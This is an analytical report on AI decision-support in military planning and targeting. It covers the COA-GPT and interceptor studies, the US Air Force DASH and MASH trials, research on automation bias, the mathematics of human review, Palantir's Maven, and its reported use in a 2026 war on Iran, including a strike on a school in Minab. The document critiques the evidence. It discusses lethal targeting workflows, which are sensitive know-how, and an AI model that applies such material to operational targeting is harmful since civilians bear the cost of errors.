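The US Army's research laboratory published an early test of the first design, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). The test used GPT-4 Turbo, now obsolete, to plan an attack in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

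The language model received short extracts from military doctrine, the mission, the positions of the bridges and a list of every unit. It returned one command for each friendly unit, either to attack a particular enemy or to move to a point and fight anything on the way. A person could comment in writing and get a revised plan. The software drafted a plan within seconds, whereas an earlier reinforcement learning agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

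Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the software and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert. That is impressive for a model not trained on the scenario, but a person supplied part of the plan. The second of two standard comments told the software to send only the scout unit to one bridge and to split most of the others into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The game also involves little chance, so each version's 50 simulations are closer to five separate results.

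The language model's plans led to more friendly losses than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because its units kept their first orders for the whole battle, while the expert and the learning agents could give new orders throughout. The enemy posed little challenge, since nearly all its units stayed in fixed positions. The scoring added 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for every retreat and every friendly unit lost. It included no points for seizing the objective, which was the goal of the mission.

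*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, a November 2025 study from the German Aerospace Center, applied the same design to interceptors. In its one simulated scenario, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets. At intervals, the program sent GPT-4o mini the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities, and the model returned a target for each interceptor. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and classical solvers did about as well.

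This result is weak evidence about the language model's judgement. In the published procedure, a classical algorithm makes the first assignment (though the text also allows a random start). The language model then has instructions to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. If the first assignment was good, a program that copied it every time would have done equally well. If the language model repeatedly gives unusable answers or takes too long, a classical solver takes over.

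Each answer took one to two seconds, while the package method solves much larger problems in a small fraction of a second. The language model trades off distance, timing and priority without anyone having to set weights for them. The study presents this as an advantage, but a commander can't read the trade-off the way they can read the weights in the helicopter study. The study leaves thorough comparison with established methods to future work.

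### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software with military crews in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat, try the tools in simulations and tell the programmers what to fix. A larger experiment in 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

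| Trial | Task | Published result on speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Decide what can be done about a target or event | Seven times as fast | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with people's, but some plans not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
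| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint battle management | None | None |

The Air Force has not named the companies or specified in its accounts which tools used language models. The trials therefore cannot show which of the two designs works better.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a first trial in which the crew worked through one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. The number of valid solutions tripled with the software. Some of that gain may have come from practice on the first scenario. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the two effects.

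### DASH-2: equal accuracy and more errors

Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures of ten plans and three plans in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from them that the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave a figure of sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The lower figure may include the time people spent reading and choosing plans, but neither officer explained how the Air Force measured speed.

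Claude warned that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both can be true, because people also draft unworkable plans. But if the software makes errors at the same rate as people and drafts far more plans, it also produces far more flawed ones.

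According to Henley, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of all plans were flawed, whoever drafted them, three plans from a human crew would include about one flawed plan, and 300 from the software would include about 90. Nobody can read 300 plans in a battle, so the software ranked them, and its ranking largely determined which ones people saw.

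The 30 per cent in this example is realistic for one tool. About 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. That is encouraging if the errors had one cause. Testing the corrected tool on new problems would show whether they did.

Claude described the errors as subtle. For example, the software might fail to allow for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather. As with the missing landing limit at the depot, the plan reads well and every step in it is possible on some other day. Breaking Defense points out that such errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. DefenseScoop, which watched part of the trial, also reports inaccurate results and messages that the software failed to recognise. One participant, Captain Steven Mohan, took these as a sign that the Air Force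 could organise its data better.

### DASH-3: the best tool against the average crew

In the third trial, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. According to the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its options met the same standard.

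This compares the best of seven teams' tools with people in general. Henley gives no score for the other tools or for the best human crew. The highest of several scores also tends to be partly luck, as in the optimiser's curse. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85 per cent and each drafted 30 plans, the best score would average about 93 per cent.

Chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The Air Force has not published how many plans it scored, but if it judged each plan either viable or not viable, a score of 97 per cent requires at least 29 plans and a score of 48 per cent at least 21. Even with samples that small, equally good planners would very rarely differ this much by chance.

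A more serious problem is that the people and the software worked under unequal conditions, as Ohlund acknowledged in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of how well each missile and jammer works. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people had to remember what they had read, and often forgot it under pressure.

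The organisers also chose problems outside the crews' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally worked on classified networks with real performance data, but here they used unclassified substitutes. An experienced crew with familiar problems and its own tools would probably have drafted viable plans more than 48 per cent of the time.

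Still, tired crews do face unfamiliar problems in war, and software may be most useful then. During DASH-2, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would normally send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, although a satellite might be able to do it without putting a crew in danger. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software that suggested using the satellite would be valuable even if its plan needed correcting.

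The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This made DASH-3 a weak test of whether the programmers had fixed the kind of subtle error Claude cited from DASH-2, a sensor that did not suit the weather. Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Their absence is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but a plan can omit a constraint even if everything it states is true.

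The published accounts do not explain who scored the plans, what made a plan "viable", or whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. Scorers who knew could have been biased for or against the software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point. This description is compatible with a 97 per cent viability rate if a plan can be workable but incomplete, or if Nguyen was describing output from other tools.

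DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can quickly draft workable plans for an unfamiliar problem once somebody has prepared the data, but much weaker evidence that the software plans better than a trained staff. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Ten plans at 97 per cent

Even if each plan has a 97 per cent chance of being viable, the chance of at least one flawed plan rises with the number that the software drafts. For ten independent plans, it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

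| Chance that each plan is viable | Chance of at least one flawed plan in ten | Average number of flawed plans in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 65% | 1 |
| 70% | 97% | 3 |

A commander carries out only one of the ten, so the important figure is the chance that this one is flawed. If the flaws have no influence on the choice, the chance is 3 per cent at the best tool's rate. But a plan that ignores a constraint often looks better than one that respects it, as the depot's 88 tonnes did beside the correct 81. If a flawed plan always ranked first, the commander would choose one 26 per cent of the time. (Reviewers who catch flawed plans would lower both figures.)

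Plans from the same program are not independent. If the software misreads the fuel consumption table, all ten plans may contain the same mistake. When plans share mistakes in this way, fewer than 26 per cent of sets contain a flaw, but comparing the plans no longer helps to find it. A staff that wants an independent second opinion needs a plan from a different tool or from people who have read the original documents.

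### Longer chains in 2026

In MASH, one tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the available means, and a third added supporting forces for the whole operation. The three tools came from different teams and exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. This was a useful technical result because the Air Force could replace one tool without rebuilding the others.

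Errors can also accumulate when tools are chained. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91 per cent of the time. Breaking Defense reports that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. At 97 per cent each, all 13 steps would be right about 67 per cent of the time, unless people or software caught errors along the way.

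The clearest figure from MASH is the impression of one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. He says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool the team could complete five or six in the same time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain part of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends showed a large gain in speed. Neither article gives the share of plans that were viable.

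The July 2026 trial compared crews working with and without the tools, and software displayed measurements of their performance as they worked. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the rules of engagement could change during the scenario, and the experiment focused on game theory and on problems with no perfect answer. These conditions are more realistic but make plans harder to score, because experts may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking, while they can usually agree on whether an aircraft has enough fuel. The account gives no figures for speed or viability.

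### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent claim

Thunderforge is a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit that uses AI agents for planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The best-known figure for it, 36% faster planning, comes from *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page by the company Scale AI on the website Defense One. The page advertises an e-book with results from the project, but cites no study and does not explain how the saving was measured.

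The figure is also ambiguous, because the title describes planning that would be 36 per cent faster, while the text describes a 36 per cent cut in planning time. A ten-day job would take about 7.4 days in the first case and 6.4 in the second.

Either saving is plausible, and both are far smaller than the DASH figures because they cover more of the work. If drafting takes a third of a staff's time, software that drafts instantly saves only that third, and the staff still has to gather information, get approval and coordinate with other headquarters. To check the claim, the commands would have to publish how long comparable plans took with and without the software, and how many needed major changes afterwards.

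## How commanders and staff use a machine's recommendation

A plan drafted by software has no effect until somebody accepts it, and that person may trust the software too much or too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more likely to be right than the person judging it. Human review, which armed forces usually present as a safeguard, is one only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

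### When does review help?

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, each a yes-or-no answer such as whether an aircraft is hostile, and 10 are wrong. Reviewers correct 2 of the 10 but also overturn 5 per cent of the 90 right ones, or 4.5 on average. Errors rise from 10 to about 12.5, so the force would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation without review.

Write *e* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* for the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* for the share of right ones that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

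*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

With *e* at 10 per cent, review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the software improves so that 2 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 49. Reviewers who overturn more than about 2 per cent of the right recommendations would then introduce more errors than they correct, even if they caught every wrong one.

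| Case | Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Reviewers catch 6 of the 10 | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Better software, same reviewers | 2 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Reviewers see only the 20 least certain cases | 10 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 9.25 |

The last row assumes that 7 of the 10 errors are among the 20 cases the software is least certain about. The reviewers are no better than before, but they now see many more errors for each right answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) arrived at a similar policy after an online fact-checking experiment. Under their policy, the AI decides the cases where it is confident, and the uncertain cases go to people along with its prediction. Their participants made less effort when the AI was confident, which is a further reason not to rely on people to check those cases.

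The condition assumes that overturning a right recommendation produces a wrong decision and that overturning a wrong one produces a right decision. That is true when there are only two answers, but a staff that rejects a workable plan may replace it with another workable plan. If 80 per cent of the replacements in the original example are good, review fixes 1.6 errors and adds 0.9, so the total falls to 9.3.

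The condition also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the ten wrong recommendations would lead to strikes on civilians, each right recommendation that reviewers overturn means a missed military target, and a commander considers a strike on civilians five times as bad as a missed target. Catching two of the wrong recommendations then prevents as much harm as 10 missed targets would do, while the reviewers' own errors cause only 4.5 missed targets.

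### What a person can add

An officer who checks a program's judgment against the same evidence adds little if the officer is less accurate than the program. Suppose an officer identifies aircraft correctly 70 per cent of the time and a program does so 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the program is right about 79 per cent of the time. An officer should overrule a program like this only for a specific reason, such as a phone call that morning reporting that a medical team has moved into the target building.

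In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did not improve on average when they received AI predictions, but they did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same scan. A military reviewer who watches the same drone video as the software has a similar problem, so agreement between them should reassure the commander less than agreement between the video and an informant.

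### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. The captain had less than four minutes to decide.

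Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The investigation supports a weaker claim, that the measurements were right and the crew misread them. The display gave the altitude as a number and left operators to work out whether it was rising, so a clearer display might have helped more than an instruction to trust the system.

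In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no link to a headquarters with a wider view. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that operators had been trained to trust the software.

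In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. The operators therefore trusted the machine partly because of their organisation's policy. Telling crews to trust the machine more would not have saved the Tornado, though it might have saved the airliner.

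### Experiments with the public

Researchers cannot learn from accidents how often people make each kind of error, because nobody investigates the engagements that went well. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft with some features hidden, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

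Participants switched after 23 per cent of the advice. For AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn estimate from their model that the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

This fits the results, but switching is not the same as automation bias, since the advice was right about as often as it was wrong. The participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 right answers, when guessing would average 2.5. A participant who was guessing would lose no accuracy by taking the advice.

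*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. The participant said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, which was random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

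| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The participants had a clue that the robot was unreliable, because it disagreed with the first group half the time, when a perfect adviser would have disagreed only 28 per cent of the time. But nobody told them how well they were doing, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. An adviser who disagrees half the time looks normal to people who think they are nearly guessing. They also could not look at the marks again, whereas a targeting officer can often ask for another image.

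### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the answer, cadets switched to follow incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of about 8 and 18 per cent.

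The cadets also distinguished between advisers more sensibly. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young members of the public responded about equally to all four kinds of adviser.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets all came from one academy and took the test three years after the students, when chatbots had become common. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the students' 52. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but not for every other difference between cadets and students.

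The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, but that figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all such trials, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

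*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched video clips through the sight of a remote gun and decided whether to shoot. The researchers added labels to some clips to imitate object-recognition software, and made some of the labels wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions, but what the person on screen was carrying often did. The cadets knew that the labels could be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

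*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of military personnel, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same work, in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and showed no evidence of automation bias.

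This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and participants could trust both too much. Measuring automation bias directly would require cases where the right answer is known and the software is wrong.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a choice with no agreed right answer. After three months of working with either a robot or a human adviser, 62 US cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the human. The study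 had no group that received no advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their answers just from being asked again.

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from how easily people could check the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Public | No | Reversed 58–67% of disputed answers |
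| Horowitz and Kahn | Public | Partly, in a few seconds | Switched after 23% of all advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Yes, in the easier rounds | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | Cadets | Yes, on the video | No detectable effect |

The participants also differ, so the table cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of having a chance to check. An experiment that gave Holbrook's task to soldiers, or Dobos's task to the public, would help separate the two.

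None of the cadets was a commander. Surveys have included more senior people, but they measure the trust officers report, which may differ from how officers act in practice. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko's earlier article, *Trust but verify* (2024), reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight.

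### Time pressure and the first option shown

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. The effect is small, but participants each made only ten decisions and were not under fire.

The Patriot crew's time pressure came from the enemy, but headquarters can also create it. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* calls this induced scarcity: superiors expect people to keep up with the software, and the hurry may bring out the biases that review is supposed to correct. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. If an officer needs half an hour to review a target properly, the analysts' targets take 50 hours a year and the system's take 25 hours a day. One officer on an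 eight-hour shift could give each of the system's targets less than ten minutes. A commander can relieve the pressure by adding reviewers or sending them fewer targets, but not by buying faster software.

A hurried reviewer is also likely to stay close to the first option on the screen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at an unrelated number before estimating the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates than those who saw 10. A reviewer has much more reason to consider the top plan in a ranked list than a random number, so the effect is probably stronger.

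In most of the experiments above, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Staff officers often see the software's plan first, so the experiments may understate its influence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request, since similar measures reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning. Both measures take up some of the time the software was meant to save. A quicker precaution is to show different officers the same plans in different orders and check whether they keep choosing whichever plan comes first.

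### What explanations can do

If people defer to a recommendation when they cannot check it, explaining it is an obvious remedy. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers.

But explanations may not help if they make people accept more recommendations of every kind. Suppose that in the example of 100 recommendations, explanations lead reviewers to overturn 2 right ones instead of 4.5, but also to catch only 1 wrong one instead of 2. That leaves 11 errors, which is better than the 12.5 from review without explanations but still worse than no review. A good explanation has to raise acceptance of right recommendations without making wrong ones more convincing. CSET warns that language models can produce made-up justifications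 and wrong information in a confident tone, which makes them a particular risk here.

Explanations also tend to describe only what is in a model, so they can miss omissions, which account for many serious errors. In the depot example, software that left out the landing limit could correctly report that its plan used all the fuel and crew-hours, even though two of the helicopters could not land. The logistics officer would learn more by comparing a plain list of the model's constraints with the order.

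### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs the skill to do the task without the software, but using the software removes the practice that maintains that skill. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, Pfaff (2026) warns that cognitive skills may decay until they are too difficult to regain when needed. Dobos and colleagues describe a similar worry about ethical judgement, which they call moral deskilling. Neither source measured the loss of skill, and a proper test would have to follow soldiers for years.

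The closest evidence comes from civilians over a much shorter period. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers took the AI away. The errors did not fade with further unaided trials, and they spread to ambiguous cases. This suggests that people had learned a wrong rule from the AI. More practice without the software might restore a lost skill, but people who have learned a wrong rule also need to have it corrected.

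Pfaff, following the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The claim about danger is too strong as a general rule. If a program makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and alert reviewers catch half, 5 remain. If a better program makes 2 errors and inattentive reviewers catch none, only 2 remain. The better program is more dangerous only if its remaining errors are much worse, or if commanders use it for riskier decisions because of its record. Both are possible. The Patriot's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but its errors were fatal when many friendly aircraft were flying.

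Rare errors make it hard to keep reviewers in practice. With 50 recommendations a day and an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer sees an error every two days on average, and one who catches a fifth of them finds one every ten days. Airport security addresses a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A headquarters could likewise plant known errors among its recommendations, as long as somebody removed them before anyone acted on them. This would give reviewers practice and provide a way to measure *c* and *f*, which are needed to tell whether the review helps.

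### Tired staffs

A staff that uses software should also be compared with a staff that works without it, since people make mistakes too, particularly when they have slept four hours and are listening to three radios. If an exhausted staff would get 20 of the 100 decisions wrong, using software with poor review would still cut the errors to 12.5, though accepting every recommendation would cut them to 10. The *Vincennes* crew misread good data under this kind of load, and the unaided crews in DASH-3 produced viable options less than half the time.

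In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) expects AI to reduce the mental burden on commanders and staffs but warns against overreliance. The expectation is reasonable, but the burden may not fall, because staff who no longer have to draft three plans may have to read ten instead. Testing this would require an exercise that measures the staff's total workload and errors over several days, with and without the tool.

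The civilian experiments also suggest that many people would do better if they relied on AI more. In the fact-checking study, participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI. Training that teaches only suspicion of machines could make this worse.

### Reliability and fit

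Pfaff argues that armed forces should not judge a model by its reliability alone. Reliability is a good standard for a program that identifies vehicles, because someone can eventually find out whether the vehicle was a tank. A plan is harder to judge by its outcome, because a plan that fails may still have been the best available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious pattern. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer.

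For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging how well the people, the software and their procedures together fit the situation they are in. The proposal has three parts:

- Representation: do the people see the relevant information in a form they can understand, without too much effort?
- Inference: do the people and the software together produce explanations that are plausible and suit the context?
- Adaptation: do decisions come in time, and does feedback lead the staff to revise its picture of the situation?

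A staff would ask these questions in every planning cycle and watch for the answers getting worse.

In the review calculation, the same software led to 12.5 errors with one procedure and 9.25 with another, so testing the model alone could not have predicted either figure. The *Vincennes* case also suggests that testing the machine alone is not enough, since the ship's radar data were accurate but the captain did not receive an accurate picture.

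Fit is much harder to measure than reliability, however, and Pfaff gives no threshold below which a system should be withdrawn. A staff that likes its software could answer all three questions favourably after almost any result. Pfaff's argument also needs a sharper line between puzzles and mysteries than exists. Nobody can say whether a single forecast of a 70 per cent chance of enemy attack was right, but a hundred such forecasts can be checked, because about 70 attacks should follow if the forecasts are accurate.

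Reliability and fit are therefore best measured together, by testing crews with the software they will use, on problems that include planted errors. CSET recommends that operators in lethal operations take an exam for a formal qualification and that their units be recertified regularly. Pfaff's argument implies that a unit would need a new test when its experienced operators leave, even if the software has not changed.

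## Deployed systems: testing, approval and responsibility

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the best-known system a US unit could bring to such a test. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Staffs now use it mainly for targeting, which means finding, checking and choosing what to strike.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven closely, list six functions that define this kind of software. Most of these functions move data and don't make decisions.

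| Function | Example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Combine sensor reports, images and stock records | Data handling |
| Generate | List likely threats and suggest which unit should engage them | Detection, ranking and perhaps optimisation |
| Enable | Let each officer build a display for a particular job | Data handling |
| Automate | Write and send target assignments in the right format | Data handling |
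| Share | Give several headquarters the same picture | Data handling |
| Interface | Pass data to older systems without retyping | Data handling |

Suggesting a unit for each threat is a version of the interceptor problem, so a solver could do it. It is not publicly clear whether Maven uses a solver, hand-written rules or a trained model for this, so outsiders cannot tell whether its suggestions come with any proof of quality.

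The published accuracy figures for Maven's object detection are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Staff who knew only the overall rate would have expected Maven to be about twice as accurate in those conditions as it was. The software has changed since then, but an overall rate can still be a poor guide to accuracy in particular conditions.

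The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and NATO bought a version for its operational command that year. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport) had Maven licences.

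### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Much of the enthusiasm for Maven rests on a comparison of staff numbers. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed the corps's use of Maven in 2024, and their figure is the number of people needed to run the targeting cycle.

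The hundredfold cut can't be attributed to Maven alone, because the two staffs worked 19 years apart and had different networks, sensors and weapons. To isolate the software's contribution, the corps would have to run the same exercise with and without it.

The comparison also doesn't include error counts. Suppose each staff handles 100 targets in a 12-hour shift. The 2,000 people can spend 240 person-hours on each target, and the 20 people can spend 2.4. The staffing figures don't show how the larger staff used the extra time. Losing those hours does no harm if they were spent copying coordinates between systems. But if an analyst used some of them to look at a new photograph and noticed a playground, the smaller staff will make an error that the larger one would have caught.

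### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by the United States in the first 38 days, about 340 a day.

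Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, wrote that March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds, so that American leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. This argument for speed is strong when the target is a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within minutes, but weaker when the target is a building.

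Striking quickly also does not mean that the strikes achieve anything. By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Like the body count in Vietnam, the number of targets struck can keep rising while the enemy gets no closer to giving up.

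### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was among the buildings hit on the first day. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the attack in detail. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total at 157 to 168.

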